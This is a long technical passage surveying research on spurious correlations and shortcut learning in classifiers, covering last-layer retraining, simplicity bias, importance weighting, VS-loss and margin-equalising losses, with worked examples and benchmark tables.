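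The control is strong evidence that the line causes errors because it shares a channel with the picture. The network relied on this channel even though rescaling had reduced the picture's contrast there to a ninth. But the line isn't correlated with the class, so there are no majority and minority groups, and the result isn't evidence about either skew.

Nagarajan and colleagues also tested many weak spurious features, using handwritten digits with a second channel of random pixels. In training, each pixel matched the class with a probability of 55% or 60%, depending on the domain. One such pixel barely predicts the class, but if there are 784 of them, as in an ordinary digit image, most of the pixels match the class in 99.7% of images even at 55%.

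At test, every pixel in the channel contradicted the class, and accuracy fell to zero. This is a much harsher test than reversing the signal at its training strength. In training, the matching pixels outnumber the others by 10% to 20% of the total on average, so the spurious signal at test is five to ten times as strong. In the linear theory, a reliance of 0.17 is enough to misclassify a majority support vector when the reversed signal is five times as strong as in training.

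### Retraining the last layer

These experiments changed the inputs and trained whole networks. Studying the last layer on its own tests the linear account more directly. In last-layer retraining, researchers train a network in the ordinary way, then freeze the earlier layers and train a new last layer on held-out data.

Last-layer retraining works best when the held-out groups are equal in size. Surprisingly, earlier work found that it also improved worst-group accuracy when the held-out data seemed as imbalanced as the training set. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) tried to explain this result in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

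One hypothesis is that retraining a network's last layer on held-out examples reduces its reliance on the spurious feature by avoiding the effects of neural collapse, in which the features of all training examples in a class converge towards the class average. Majority examples dominate that average, so a last layer trained on collapsed features would fit the majority. Held-out examples do not collapse, so a new last layer trained on them might approach a maximum-margin boundary that ignores the spurious feature. Expecting the boundary to ignore that feature is optimistic, because a maximum-margin boundary can use it when there is geometric skew.

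Hill and colleagues tested each part of this hypothesis on four datasets, using a ResNet-50 for Waterbirds and CelebA and the language model BERT-Base for CivilComments and MultiNLI. To detect collapse, they measured the ratio of the spread of features within classes to the spread between class averages, which should approach zero as features collapse. It did not approach zero during ordinary training, or even after more than three times the usual number of steps.

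They then trained a support vector machine on the held-out features and compared the direction of its weights with that of the retrained layer's weights. After ten times the usual number of steps, the retrained layer had still not reached the maximum-margin solution, as one would expect from the very slow convergence that Soudry and colleagues proved.

Finally, Hill and colleagues measured whether a group's smallest margin in the held-out data predicted the group's test accuracy. The table gives the range of correlations across the groups in each dataset. They used Swin-Tiny, an image network with a Transformer design, to check that the results were not specific to ResNets.

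| Dataset | Network | Lowest correlation | Highest correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 0.266 | 0.288 |
| CelebA | ResNet-50 | 0.458 | 0.526 |
| CivilComments | BERT-Base | −0.143 | 0.055 |
| MultiNLI | BERT-Base | 0.210 | 0.497 |
| Waterbirds | Swin-Tiny | 0.160 | 0.234 |
| CelebA | Swin-Tiny | 0.296 | 0.468 |

The correlations are weak to moderate, but this is not evidence against geometric skew. At the maximum-margin solution, every group with a support vector has a smallest margin of exactly 1, however accurate the classifier is on new members of that group. In the two-distance example, both groups have a smallest margin of 1, yet the classifier misclassifies a new cow on sand at distance 1. The measure also, unusually, counts only correctly classified examples, so a group can have many errors without lowering its smallest margin.

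The slow convergence is a bigger problem for the linear account, because the bounds on R describe a classifier that the last layer does not reach in practice, even after far more training than usual. How much a real last layer relies on the spurious feature therefore depends partly on what gradient descent has learned by the time training stops.

### Why retraining helps

After rejecting their first hypothesis, Hill and colleagues tested whether retraining helps because the held-out groups are better balanced. They varied the minority group's size from 5% to 100% of the majority's, separately for initial training and retraining, while keeping the amount of data in each stage fixed. Retraining clearly helped only when the held-out data were more balanced than the original training data, and it did harm when they were less balanced.

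A retrained layer also had similar worst-group accuracy to a whole network trained at the same group ratio. As the ratio varied, the correlation between the two accuracies averaged more than 0.9 on Waterbirds and CivilComments. It was less consistent on CelebA, where it fell to 0.35 at one setting. On MultiNLI, accuracy dropped as the groups approached equal size, so perfect balance is not always best.

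Better balance also explains much of the earlier success of retraining. On Waterbirds, retraining usually uses half of the validation set. The training set has 56 waterbirds on land and 1,057 on water, while the validation set has 133 of each. On CelebA and CivilComments, the earlier work had balanced the classes in a way that made the original network worse, so retraining had more room to improve it. Another method, automatic feature reweighting, gives more weight to held-out examples that the original network predicts badly, many of which belong to the minority.

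On CelebA, giving the rarer class more weight throughout training led to very poor worst-group accuracy, but retraining only the last layer with balanced classes raised it to within one standard deviation of the best class-balanced network's accuracy. The earlier layers must therefore have contained enough information about hair colour, which the last layer was using badly. Because the last layer is a linear classifier, a theory of linear classifiers is relevant to these networks, even if the maximum-margin limit is not.

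Balancing the groups removes the difference in their counts and also tends to equalise the distances of their nearest examples, so we cannot tell from balancing which skew was responsible. Hill and colleagues leave open how a better group ratio changes the weights on the core and spurious features.

### Reliance without a wide margin

If a preference for wide margins were the only cause, a loss that stops the margins from growing would remove the problem. Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, show that it need not. They analyse a linear network trained with squared loss on data that form several Gaussian clusters. Suppose cluster k has a share π_k of the data, its centre is at distance ‖μ_k‖ from the origin, and every cluster has variance σ² in each direction. If the directions of the centres are perpendicular, the size of the network's weight on the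 direction of cluster k is

π_k‖μ_k‖ / (σ² + π_k‖μ_k‖²).

When the variance is zero, a cluster's share of the data cancels out and doesn't affect its weight. When the variance is 0.1 and the centres are at distance 1, a cluster with 45% of the data gets a weight of 0.82 and a cluster with 5% gets 0.33.

In this formula, each cluster has its own direction, so no single feature works for all groups. But a similar effect occurs when the groups share the shape feature. If we add a variance of 0.1 in both directions to the four-point data with B = 1 and a 90% majority, least squares gives the background 0.17 times the weight of shape. With a variance of 1, the ratio rises to 0.59. The added variance acts exactly like the ridge penalty studied by Bombari and Mondelli. The variance also makes shape a noisy predictor of the label, so the background carries extra information.

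The result for squared loss applies to margin control too. Suppose we add a penalty of λ/2 times the squared score f² to the logistic loss. When λ is large, the scores stay close to zero, where the logistic loss is nearly log 2 − yf/2. Adding the penalty and completing the square gives

(λ/2) · (f − y/(2λ))² + a constant,

which is a squared loss with smaller targets. The boundary is therefore the same as under squared loss, and it can still favour the larger clusters. In a small non-linear network trained on four clusters, Lim and colleagues found that the boundary moved towards the result for squared loss as the penalty grew.

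Lim and colleagues' experiments with a ResNet-18 are harder to interpret. They define the availability of a set of labels as its alignment with the directions in which the network learns fastest. On Waterbirds and CelebA, "shortcut labels" had higher availability than the true labels. But they used the network's own test predictions to choose shortcut labels that matched what it had learned, so it is not surprising that the network learns quickly in the direction of those labels.

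### Simple features first

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024) define simplicity bias as the tendency of deep models to rely too much on simple features. They credit Shah and colleagues (2020) with identifying it as a possible reason networks generalise badly to new conditions. Nagarajan and colleagues deliberately excluded this explanation by studying tasks where the invariant feature is as simple as the spurious one. In real photographs, the background may well be easier to learn than the animal.

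Tsoy and Konstantinov prove that in two-layer networks that start from small weights, the features cluster around a few directions early in training. These directions don't depend on the number of neurons. *Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation* (Deng, Yang and colleagues, 2023) analyses a two-layer convolutional network and concludes that a spurious feature can dominate when the groups are imbalanced and the feature is easy to learn.

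*SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* gives a more detailed account of how training comes to favor an easy feature. Each input has d entries, each +1 or −1. The signal is the exclusive-or of two entries, neither of which predicts the label on its own, and the shortcut is a third entry that matches the label except in a minority of examples.

At first, the spurious weight and the signal weights grow by similar percentages. But the spurious weight also receives a constant push, larger by a factor of about √d, because its entry by itself is correlated with the label. The spurious weight therefore grows large first. Majority examples then have wide margins and contribute little to the gradient, so the gradient is too small for the signal weights to catch up.

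Glasgow (2024) proved that, without a shortcut, such a network can learn the signal from about d examples, up to powers of log d. With the shortcut, the network still gets almost every minority example wrong after that much training. Every step uses new data, so this failure doesn't involve memorising the minority.

The theorem applies only when the minority's share, λ, is much smaller than 1/log d, so the minority has to become ever rarer as the inputs grow. There is no full proof for a fixed share. In simulations with 100 entries and a large enough minority, the network began to learn the signal at around step 500 and eventually classified both groups correctly. Some neurons specialised in the signal and others in the shortcut, which the network never completely unlearned.

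A simplified model of one neuron gives an idea of the delay. The shortcut's contribution to the margin settles at

γ* = ln((1 − λ)/λ),

which is also the value that logistic regression would learn from the shortcut alone. If the signal weight starts at a small value s, it overtakes the shortcut weight after a time of about

ln(√γ*/s) / (2λ(1 − λ)γ*).

For s = 0.01, this is 13 when the minority makes up 10% of the data, 59 at 1% and 404 at 0.1%. The formula is unreliable when the groups are nearly equal. With a 40% minority it gives 21, longer than at 10%, because the model ties the neuron's overall strength to its shortcut weight.

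Statistical skew causes a similar delay in the four-point data, but there the linear classifier is given shape as an input feature, while the network has to learn to extract the signal.

### When the shortcut wins at the start

Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, derive a simple condition for a shortcut to dominate early training. They give the core and spurious features strengths β_c and β_s, and write α for the majority's share of the data. Their condition is

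β_s(2α − 1) > β_c.

If the spurious feature is strong enough relative to the core feature, there is an initial period of training in which the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example. To meet this condition, the spurious feature has to be more than 1.25 times as strong as the core feature with a 90% majority, and more than five times as strong with a 60% majority. With equal groups, the condition can't be met.

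The first gradient step on the four-point data points along (1, (2p − 1)B), where p is the majority's share, so a minority example's margin is proportional to 1 − (2p − 1)B². The margin is negative when (2p − 1)B² is greater than 1. This is Fazla and Hashemi's condition if strength means squared size, with β_c = 1 and β_s = B².

The result resembles the linear one because the proof uses the neural tangent kernel regime, in which a very wide network's features hardly change during training. Such a network behaves like a linear classifier on fixed features, so the result extends the linear account without explaining how networks learn features. The theorem also gives no minimum length for the initial period.

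In this model, the classifier favors a simple or strong spurious feature over the core feature only when the groups are imbalanced. Nagarajan and colleagues note that earlier theories of simplicity bias usually assume both features predict the label perfectly. That assumption corresponds to α = 1, where the condition becomes β_s > β_c and the classifier favors the stronger feature.

Fazla and Hashemi separated Waterbirds photographs into birds and backgrounds and tracked a ResNet50's outputs for each during training. Averaged over one majority group, landbirds on land, the outputs for backgrounds alone settled much sooner than those for birds alone. The experiment supports the order of learning but doesn't test the condition, because Fazla and Hashemi didn't measure the two strengths.

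They then used this order to choose training images. They trained one network to learn the spurious feature and a second to learn what the first had missed. They used the two networks' losses to select a tenth of the training set, favouring images on which the first network had a high loss. The table gives the worst-group accuracy of new networks trained on different selections, for Waterbirds and a set of coloured digits.

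| Training images | Waterbirds | Coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| All images | 81.2% | 56.6% |
| Random tenth | 62.2% | 1.8% |
| Tenth chosen by the two networks | 91.9% | 83.4% |
| Tenth chosen using group labels | 92.7% | 71.7% |

A tenth of the Waterbirds training set is about 480 images, and the whole set has 240 minority images, so the selection can include nearly all of them and an equal number of majority images. Its success is consistent with Hill and colleagues' finding that group balance matters more than how the last layer reaches its solution.

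### Gaps that skew does not explain

The training method can change how much a network relies on a shortcut even when the data, and therefore both skews, stay the same. In *Implicit Regularization of SGD Reduces Shortcut Learning*, Mirzaie and colleagues (2026) proved that stochastic gradient descent suppresses dependence on spurious features in linear models, and found the same effect in deep networks on several benchmarks. Full gradient descent did not reduce this dependence and sometimes increased it. These results are compatible with the XOR result, because a method can reduce reliance on a shortcut and still learn the shortcut first.

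Removing both skews doesn't make a network fully robust. The network trained on the balanced CIFAR-10 control set still relied somewhat on the coloured lines, even though a linear classifier wouldn't be expected to use them on an easy-to-learn task.

In *Evaluating the Impact of Geometric and Statistical Skews on Out-of-Distribution Generalization Performance*, Lynch, Kaddour and Silva (2022) built a dataset that avoided every source of spurious correlation they could think of between interpretable factors. Classifiers were still less accurate on new distributions than on the training distribution. Some correlation may have remained in details that people don't easily recognise, such as fine texture. A new distribution can also change how the objects themselves look, and balancing the backgrounds would not then close the accuracy gap.

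## Weights and losses that change the margin

If a training set has few cows on sand, an obvious remedy is to make mistakes on them count for more. Importance weighting, or reweighting, multiplies the loss of each minority photograph by a weight, often the ratio of the group sizes, so that both groups count equally in the total loss. This requires group labels for the training photographs, because the weight depends on the background as well as the class.

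In the four-point data, giving minority examples a weight of 9 offsets the nine-to-one imbalance. The two groups' gradients on the background weight then cancel, so it stays at zero throughout training. Reweighting therefore removes statistical skew but has no lasting effect on geometric skew.

### Why loss weights fade

Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021), in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?*, explain this with whole-number weights. Giving a photograph a weight of 9 has the same effect as adding eight copies of it. Copies don't change the maximum-margin classifier that gradient descent approaches on separable data, so the weights make no difference in the limit.

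The two-distance example shows how slowly the effect wears off. Its cow on grass is at (1, 2) and its cow on sand is at (4, −2). These directions are perpendicular, so each group's margin grows independently of the other's. With nine majority photographs for each minority one, an exponential loss and a minority weight of ω, gradient flow gives

majority margin = ln(1 + 4.5t)

minority margin = ln(1 + 2ωt).

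The next table shows the resulting ratio w_sp/w_inv. A new cow on sand at distance 1 is misclassified when the ratio exceeds 0.5.

| Minority weight ω | First step | t = 1 | t = 100 | t = 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.23 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 100 | −0.44 | 0.11 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.75 |

Late in training, the weight ω adds a constant ln ω to the minority's margin, while both margins keep growing like ln t, so a larger weight only postpones the failure. The ratio passes 0.5 at about t = 3 when ω = 9 and at about t = 440 when ω = 100.

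*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) proves that, for any weights between two positive limits, the classifier still converges to the maximum-margin direction at a rate of 1/ln t. The weights affect only a constant in the bound. That constant is smallest when each example's share of the weight matches its share of the support-vector multipliers.

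In the two-distance example, the majority's share of the multipliers is four fifths. A minority weight of 2.25 gives exactly this split, so the ratio is 0.75 from the first step. This weight therefore speeds up convergence but does not protect the minority.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, already observed the fading in neural networks. They trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs, with class weights ranging from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of test images that the network labelled as dogs, but after 1,000 passes through the data the two had no clear relation. When each weighting's prediction was decided by a majority vote over nine runs, 82% of the differently weighted models agreed on a test image, on average. Runs that differed only in their random seed agreed 78% of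 the time.

The effect of the weights can take longer to fade than a typical training run lasts. Fine-tuning BERT normally takes three or four passes through the data, but when Byrd and Lipton used extreme weights, its predictions took more than 100 passes to settle.

Changing the weights during training, as GroupDRO does, doesn't necessarily help either. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove that such methods reach the same solution as ordinary training if they drive the training loss to zero. For a linear model with squared loss, this is because every gradient step is a weighted sum of the training inputs, so the model can only move within the space those inputs span. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point in that space fits all the targets, whatever weights the method used.

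In a check on six images of handwritten digits (five zeros and a one), ordinary training, fixed weights and GroupDRO all converged to the same linear model. The result also extends to very wide neural networks, provided that each example's weight converges to a positive value.

### Stopping early and penalising large weights

Reweighting works if training stops before its effect has worn off. In the two-distance example, the classifier with a minority weight of 9 fits all the training photographs from the first step, so stopping before t = 3 doesn't lower training accuracy. In a real problem, someone has to choose when to stop, and they can't tell from a validation set without minority examples when accuracy on the minority starts to fall.

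An L2 penalty has a similar effect because it stops the weights from growing. If we add (λ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, the margins in the two-distance example solve

majority margin · e^(majority margin) = 4.5/λ

minority margin · e^(minority margin) = 2ω/λ.

With a minority weight of 9, the ratio w_sp/w_inv is 0.43 at λ = 1 and 0.61 at λ = 0.01, and it returns to 0.75 as λ shrinks to zero. A weak penalty therefore has much the same effect as no penalty. This agrees with Zhai and colleagues, who found that, for squared loss, regularisation changes the result only if it noticeably lowers training performance.

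Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the importance weights' effect in their networks. Dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, did not, probably because it doesn't limit the norm of the network's parameters. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025), a small follow-up study, also reports that importance weights matter mostly early in training. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations*, a stronger L2 penalty lowered the worst-group error of large reweighted models but raised their average error.

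The strength of the reweighting therefore depends on the penalty, a setting with no obvious connection to it. Byrd and Lipton ask how to choose the right penalty for a given set of weights, but their experiments don't provide a rule.

### Asking for a larger margin

To change the maximum-margin solution, we can require a larger margin from the minority. If each minority photograph needs a margin of at least D instead of 1, the constraints for four mirrored points become

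cow on grass: m_maj · w_inv + R ≥ 1

cow on sand: m_min · w_inv − R ≥ D.

When both hold with equality, solving them as before gives

w_inv = (1 + D)/(m_maj + m_min)

R = (m_min − D · m_maj)/(m_maj + m_min).

With distances of 1 and 4, R is (4 − D)/5. The table shows what happens as D grows.

| D | w_inv | R | Distance, majority | Distance, minority | New photographs misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
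| 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 2.00 | 2.00 | cows on sand with shape below 1.5 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.58 | 3.16 | cows on sand with shape below 0.67 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | none |
| 6 | 1.4 | −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.24 | cows on grass with shape below 0.29 |
| 9 | 2.0 | −1.0 | 0.49 | 4.37 | cows on grass with shape below 0.5 |

At D = 4, the solution is the invariant-only classifier. Above that, the classifier treats grass as evidence for a camel. The right value of D is m_min/m_maj, the ratio of the distances, and it doesn't depend on the number of photographs in each group. Setting D to the ratio of the group sizes, which is 9 here, overcorrects. In the four-point data, the distances are equal, so any D above 1 creates a reliance on the spurious feature.

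A small increase in D has no effect if the minority is very far from the boundary. If the minority is at 20 instead of 4, its margin is 3.2 even when the classifier is fitted to the majority alone. R therefore stays at 0.8 until D exceeds 3.2, and reaches zero at D = 20.

### The VS-loss

Kini, Oymak and colleagues (2021), in *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization*, found a loss that leads gradient descent to unequal margins of this kind. Their vector-scaling loss, or VS-loss, for an example in group g is

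ω_g · log(1 + e^(ι_g − Δ_g · margin)).

The loss has a weight ω_g, an additive term ι_g and a multiplicative factor Δ_g for each group, so it requires group labels in training but not at test time.

Once the margins are large, this loss is close to ω_g · e^(ι_g) · e^(−Δ_g · margin). The additive term therefore acts like another loss weight and fades in the same way. The factor Δ_g stays in the exponent next to the margin. Kini and colleagues prove that, on separable data, the direction of the solution tends to that of the shortest weights satisfying

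Δ_g · margin ≥ 1 for every training example.

This is the unequal-margin optimization problem with D = Δ_maj/Δ_min. The minority group has the smaller factor, so it has to reach a larger margin.

Early in training, a smaller factor has the opposite effect. When all scores are zero, the gradient for an example is proportional to ω_g · Δ_g, so a minority factor of 1/4 makes the gradient for each minority photograph only a quarter as large. Kini and colleagues recommend compensating with the additive terms. A loss weight can also compensate, as the two-distance example shows with the exponential form of the loss.

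| Loss | w_sp/w_inv, first step | t = 1 | t = 100 | t = 1,000,000 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.23 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Minority factor 1/4 | 1.75 | 1.46 | 0.42 | 0.12 | 0 |
| Minority factor 1/4, minority weight 16 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0 |

Kini and colleagues tested the loss on Waterbirds with a ResNet50, training for 300 passes through the data. They set each group's factor to the ratio of its size to the largest group's size, raised to the power 0.3. The largest group has about 60 times as many images as the smallest, so the smallest must reach a margin about 3.4 times as large. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over ten runs.

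| Loss | Alone | With GroupDRO |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.1% | 75.2% |
| Additive terms only | 70.1% | 74.3% |
| Multiplicative factors only | 75.4% | 79.9% |
| Both (VS-loss) | 76.7% | 78.9% |

In line with the theory, the multiplicative factors account for most of the gain, while the additive terms alone make a two-point difference, which is within the variation between runs. Kini and colleagues did not tune the exponent for this dataset, so the results may understate what the method can do.

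### A bound for Gaussian groups

*On how to avoid exacerbating spurious correlations when models are overparameterized* (Behnia, Wang and Thrampoulidis, 2022) proves that the VS-loss can achieve a low worst-group error. In the paper's model, the core features have mean yμ_c and the spurious features have mean aμ_s, where a equals the label y in the majority and −y in the minority. Each of the d features also has independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. E denotes the total signal ‖μ_c‖² + ‖μ_s‖², and F denotes the difference ‖μ_c‖² − ‖μ_s‖².

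The theorem holds with probability at least 1 − δ and requires, for a large constant C,

n ≥ C log(1/δ), ‖μ_c‖² ≥ C log(n/δ), d ≥ C · E · n and d ≥ C · n² log(n/δ),

where n is the number of training examples. It also assumes that the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one, so F ≥ 0. Gradient descent starts from zero with a small step size and uses the exponential form of the loss. Each Δ_g lies between half and twice the group's share of the data, and the products ω_g · e^(ι_g) are inversely proportional to Δ_g². For a factor of 1/4, this is the minority weight of 16 used above. Under these conditions,

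worst-group error ≤ Q(cE/√d),

where c is a positive constant and Q(x) is the probability that a standard Gaussian exceeds x. The bound tends to zero if E grows faster than √d, however unequal the groups are.

Setting the factors by group size was wrong in the two-distance example, but here it is right, because the classifier can memorise. With so many features, the noise parts of different examples are nearly perpendicular and have a squared length of about d. An example's margin then comes almost entirely from its own noise, so its multiplier is about its margin divided by d. A group's total is therefore

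A_g ≈ (number of examples × margin)/d.

The spurious weight is proportional to A_maj − A_min, the difference between the majority's and minority's totals. Under an ordinary loss, all the margins are equal, so the majority's total is larger in proportion to its size. If Δ_g is each group's share of the data, each group's margin is inversely proportional to its size, so the two totals are equal and the spurious weight is zero.

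Suppose there are 900 majority and 100 minority examples, 100 million features, and core and spurious signals of equal strength with E = 3,000. By this approximation, the ordinary maximum-margin classifier misclassifies about 17% of new minority examples and almost no new majority examples. Setting the factors to the groups' shares gives both groups an error of about 0.2%.

The same approximation gives an error of about Q(2‖μ_c‖² · √(n_min/d)) when the minority is small. The proved bound lacks the factor √n_min, so it doesn't improve as the number of minority examples grows. The condition on d is also strict, requiring about seven million features for 1,000 training examples even with C = 1. Behnia and colleagues think this condition comes from their method of proof.

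### What additive adjustment cannot do

A second theorem covers losses with Δ_g = 1 in both groups. Whatever the weights and additive terms, Behnia and colleagues show that the worst-group error is at least

Q(cE√(n/d) · (1/ρ + F/E + c₁√(log(n/δ)/E))),

where ρ is the number of majority examples per minority example. A large ρ and a strong spurious signal (a small F/E) both make this lower bound higher. When ρ is large enough, the error can't fall below some positive constant, while the error with the VS-loss tends to zero.

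The paper's numerical illustration doesn't work, however, because it uses d^(1/8) examples and a group ratio of d^(5/16), which leaves fewer than one minority example. In general, with n = d^ε and E = d^β, the comparison includes minority examples only if β is at most (1 + ε)/2. For n = d^(1/8), this restricts β to values between 1/2 and 9/16, where the conclusion holds, but the paper allows values up to 7/8.

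The VS-loss also tolerates some wrong labels. If each label is flipped with a small probability ξ, the bound becomes ξ + Q(cE/√d), even though the classifier fits every training label, including the wrong ones. With this many features, the classifier can memorise a wrong label with little effect on its predictions for other examples.

### Loss weights that last

Instead of adding factors to the exponent, Wang and colleagues keep the loss weights and replace the logistic loss with one that falls more slowly. For large margins, their loss is close to 1/margin^α. They prove that, on separable data, gradient descent then converges to the direction that minimises

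Σ (weight of example i)/(margin of example i)^α

over all separating weights of norm 1. The loss weights remain in this limit, and so do the numbers of copies.

For α = 1, the ratio w_sp/w_inv in the two-distance example is 0.92 without extra weight on the minority and 0.47 with a weight of 9. It reaches zero at a weight of 144. Without weighting, a loss of this kind is worse than the logistic loss here, because the majority's larger size keeps affecting the classifier however long training runs.

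Wang and colleagues analyse a related problem, in which one class is much rarer than the other and features far outnumber examples. If the larger class has ρ times as many examples, the rare class needs a weight of about ρ³, not ρ, again because the totals have to match. The slope of 1/margin is proportional to 1/margin², and an example's multiplier is proportional to its margin, so the weight is proportional to the cube of the margin. A weight of ρ³ therefore makes the margin ρ times as large, as the factors in Behnia and colleagues' theorem do. In the two-distance example, the same rule would give a weight of 729 and overshoot, with a ratio of −0.18.

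Wang and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, the error of their classifier can tend to zero in a setting where the maximum-margin classifier has an error of at least 1/8. They tested the loss on a 2% sample of CelebA whose smallest group had 33 photographs, training without regularisation until the network fitted every example. Reweighting had little effect with the usual cross-entropy loss but improved accuracy with theirs, and squaring the weights improved it further. Combined with GroupDRO, their loss gave a worst-group accuracy 8 points higher than the VS-loss. All these methods used group labels in training.

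### When fitting every example rules out invariance

*Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) seems to contradict these positive results. It proves that, for some data, every linear classifier that separates the training set with a certain margin has a robust error of at least 1/2, whatever method produced it, including methods that use information about where each example came from.

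The data come from two environments, such as two regions where people photograph cows and camels. In both, an example with label y is y(μ_c + θμ_s) plus Gaussian noise, where the directions of μ_c and μ_s are random and unknown. θ describes how the background relates to the label. It is 1 in the larger environment, where the background always agrees with the label, and θ₂ in the smaller one. The robust error is the highest error over all θ from −1 to 1. The ends of this range correspond to Behnia and colleagues' majority and minority, so the two papers use essentially the same measure of error.

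The proof first shows that the part of a classifier outside the span of the training examples has almost no effect on its predictions, because nothing in the data reveals how that part relates to μ_c or μ_s. The rest of the classifier is a combination of training examples. If A₁ and A₂ are the two environments' totals in this combination, the core signal contributes about

‖μ_c‖² · (A₁ + A₂)

to a new example's margin, and the spurious signal contributes about

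θ · ‖μ_s‖² · (A₁ + θ₂A₂).

To classify N₁ examples from the larger environment with normalized margin γ, the classifier needs an A₁ of at least about N₁γ. Here γ is the margin divided by the norm of the weights and by the typical length of an example's noise. The limit on the classifier's norm keeps A₂ below about √N₂, where N₂ is the size of the smaller environment. If θ₂ is zero, nothing in the smaller environment cancels A₁, and a strong enough spurious signal outweighs the core signal.

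The theorem therefore requires

‖μ_s‖²/‖μ_c‖² ≥ C · (1 + √N₂/(N₁γ)) and θ₂ > −N₁γ/√(288N₂),

with a constant C above 1. It also needs a large number of features. For environments of 800 and 100 examples and the largest γ that the theorem covers, 1/120, the spurious signal has to be at least 2.5C times as strong as the core signal, and θ₂ has to be above −0.04. For a margin a tenth as large, these limits become 16C and −0.004. Wald and colleagues conclude that their result essentially prevents any method that separates the training data from being consistently invariant. That is fair for arbitrarily small margins, but only if the spurious signal can be arbitrarily strong.

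The two results don't conflict. Behnia and colleagues assume that the core signal is at least as strong as the spurious one, while Wald and colleagues assume that it is weaker by at least a constant factor. The minority in Behnia and colleagues' model also has θ₂ = −1, so its examples can cancel the majority's contribution to the spurious weight. Wald and colleagues' theorem covers θ₂ = −1 only if the larger environment has more than about 4,600 times as many examples as the smaller one. Even then, the theorem applies only to classifiers with a margin γ of more than about 17√N₂/N₁, so it doesn't cover the VS-loss solution, which has a margin of only about √N₂/N₁.

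Wald and colleagues also give a method that succeeds where separating classifiers fail. It uses half of the data to build two classifiers, one per environment, by averaging label times features. It then uses the other half to combine them, requiring cows to get the same average score in both environments. With enough data, this constraint cancels the spurious signal. The combination has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't memorise individual examples to satisfy the constraint. The method needs environment labels, and the final classifier generally doesn't fit the whole training set.

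In an experiment on Waterbirds, linear classifiers were trained on random features with a penalty on the difference in false negative rates between backgrounds. With an ordinary one-stage method, the penalty stopped working at about 1,000 features, when the classifier began to fit every training image. With a two-stage method, the penalty reduced the difference by about 20% on average, regardless of the number of features. This supports the theory, although most of the difference remained.

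### Making all margins equal

The VS-loss gives the minority a larger margin. Puli and colleagues instead propose giving all examples the same margin, without identifying the minority.

Their starting point is the linear task from their simulation, with a perfect shape feature, a background of size B and many noise features. They prove that the maximum-margin classifier relies more on the background than on shape, so that R > w_inv, with high probability if

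n_min < n/10, d ≥ C₁ · n_min · log(3n) and B > C₂ · √(d/n_min).

Accuracy on new minority examples is then at most 50%. The proof constructs a classifier that fits the majority examples using the background and the minority examples using their own noise. The noise weights raise the margin of each minority example by an amount proportional to d, but change the margins of majority examples by only about √(n_min · d). When d is large compared with n_min, this classifier has a smaller norm than one that relies mainly on shape.

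Puli and colleagues stress that this can happen with fewer features than examples, so the model need not be overparameterised. But for a fixed minority share, the required number of features d grows slightly faster than the number of examples n, so with enough data the condition holds only if there are more features than examples. Their simulation may not meet the condition. It had 300 features, while the condition requires about 800 · C₁ for 1,000 examples with a 10% minority. The simulation is still good evidence that the failure occurs outside the range of the proof.

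The remedy follows from a second theorem. If there are fewer features than examples and every training margin is exactly b, the weights must be b on shape and zero on every other feature. These weights produce that margin because shape is always +1 or −1, and they are the only solution because there are more equations than unknown weights.

The guarantee depends on every animal being equally easy to recognise. In the two-distance example, equal margins require

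w_inv + 2w_sp = 4w_inv − 2w_sp,

so w_sp = 0.75 · w_inv and R stays at 0.6 when the margins are 1. The invariant-only classifier has margins of 1 and 4, which a loss that favours equal margins would penalise. A neural network might avoid this by learning a feature that depends on which animal is present but not on how clear it is, although the theorem doesn't show that it would.

With more features than examples, many classifiers give every training example the same margin. The ordinary maximum-margin classifier already does this in some very high-dimensional linear problems, where every training example is a support vector. Requiring equal margins then leaves the classifier unchanged if we still choose the shortest weight vector. Puli and colleagues acknowledge that equal margins don't determine a unique solution in this case and turn to experiments.

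They tested four losses that discourage large margins:

- σ-damp multiplies the margin by a factor that shrinks as the margin grows, before applying the logistic loss. With a temperature T, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.28T. The paper gives 0.278T, which is the value of the margin after damping.
- σ-stitch follows the logistic loss up to a chosen margin and rises after it.
- Marg-log adds a penalty proportional to log(1 + f²), where f is the score.
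- Spectral decoupling, an earlier method, adds a penalty proportional to f².

The next table gives worst-group accuracy when neither the training set nor the validation set has group labels. Two of the methods in the table first train an ordinary network and use its predictions to guess the groups. Just Train Twice (JTT) then gives more weight to the examples this network misclassified, while Correct-n-Contrast (CNC) trains a second network to represent examples of the same class similarly across the guessed groups.

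| Method | CelebA | Waterbirds | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 57.5% | 69.1% | 60.7% |
| JTT | 53.3% | 71.7% | 53.4% |
| CNC | 67.8% | 60.0% | 61.4% |
| σ-damp | 70.8% | 74.8% | 65.6% |
| σ-stitch | 76.7% | 74.5% | 66.0% |
| Marg-log | 74.2% | 77.9% | 66.8% |
| Spectral decoupling | 70.3% | 78.7% | 67.8% |

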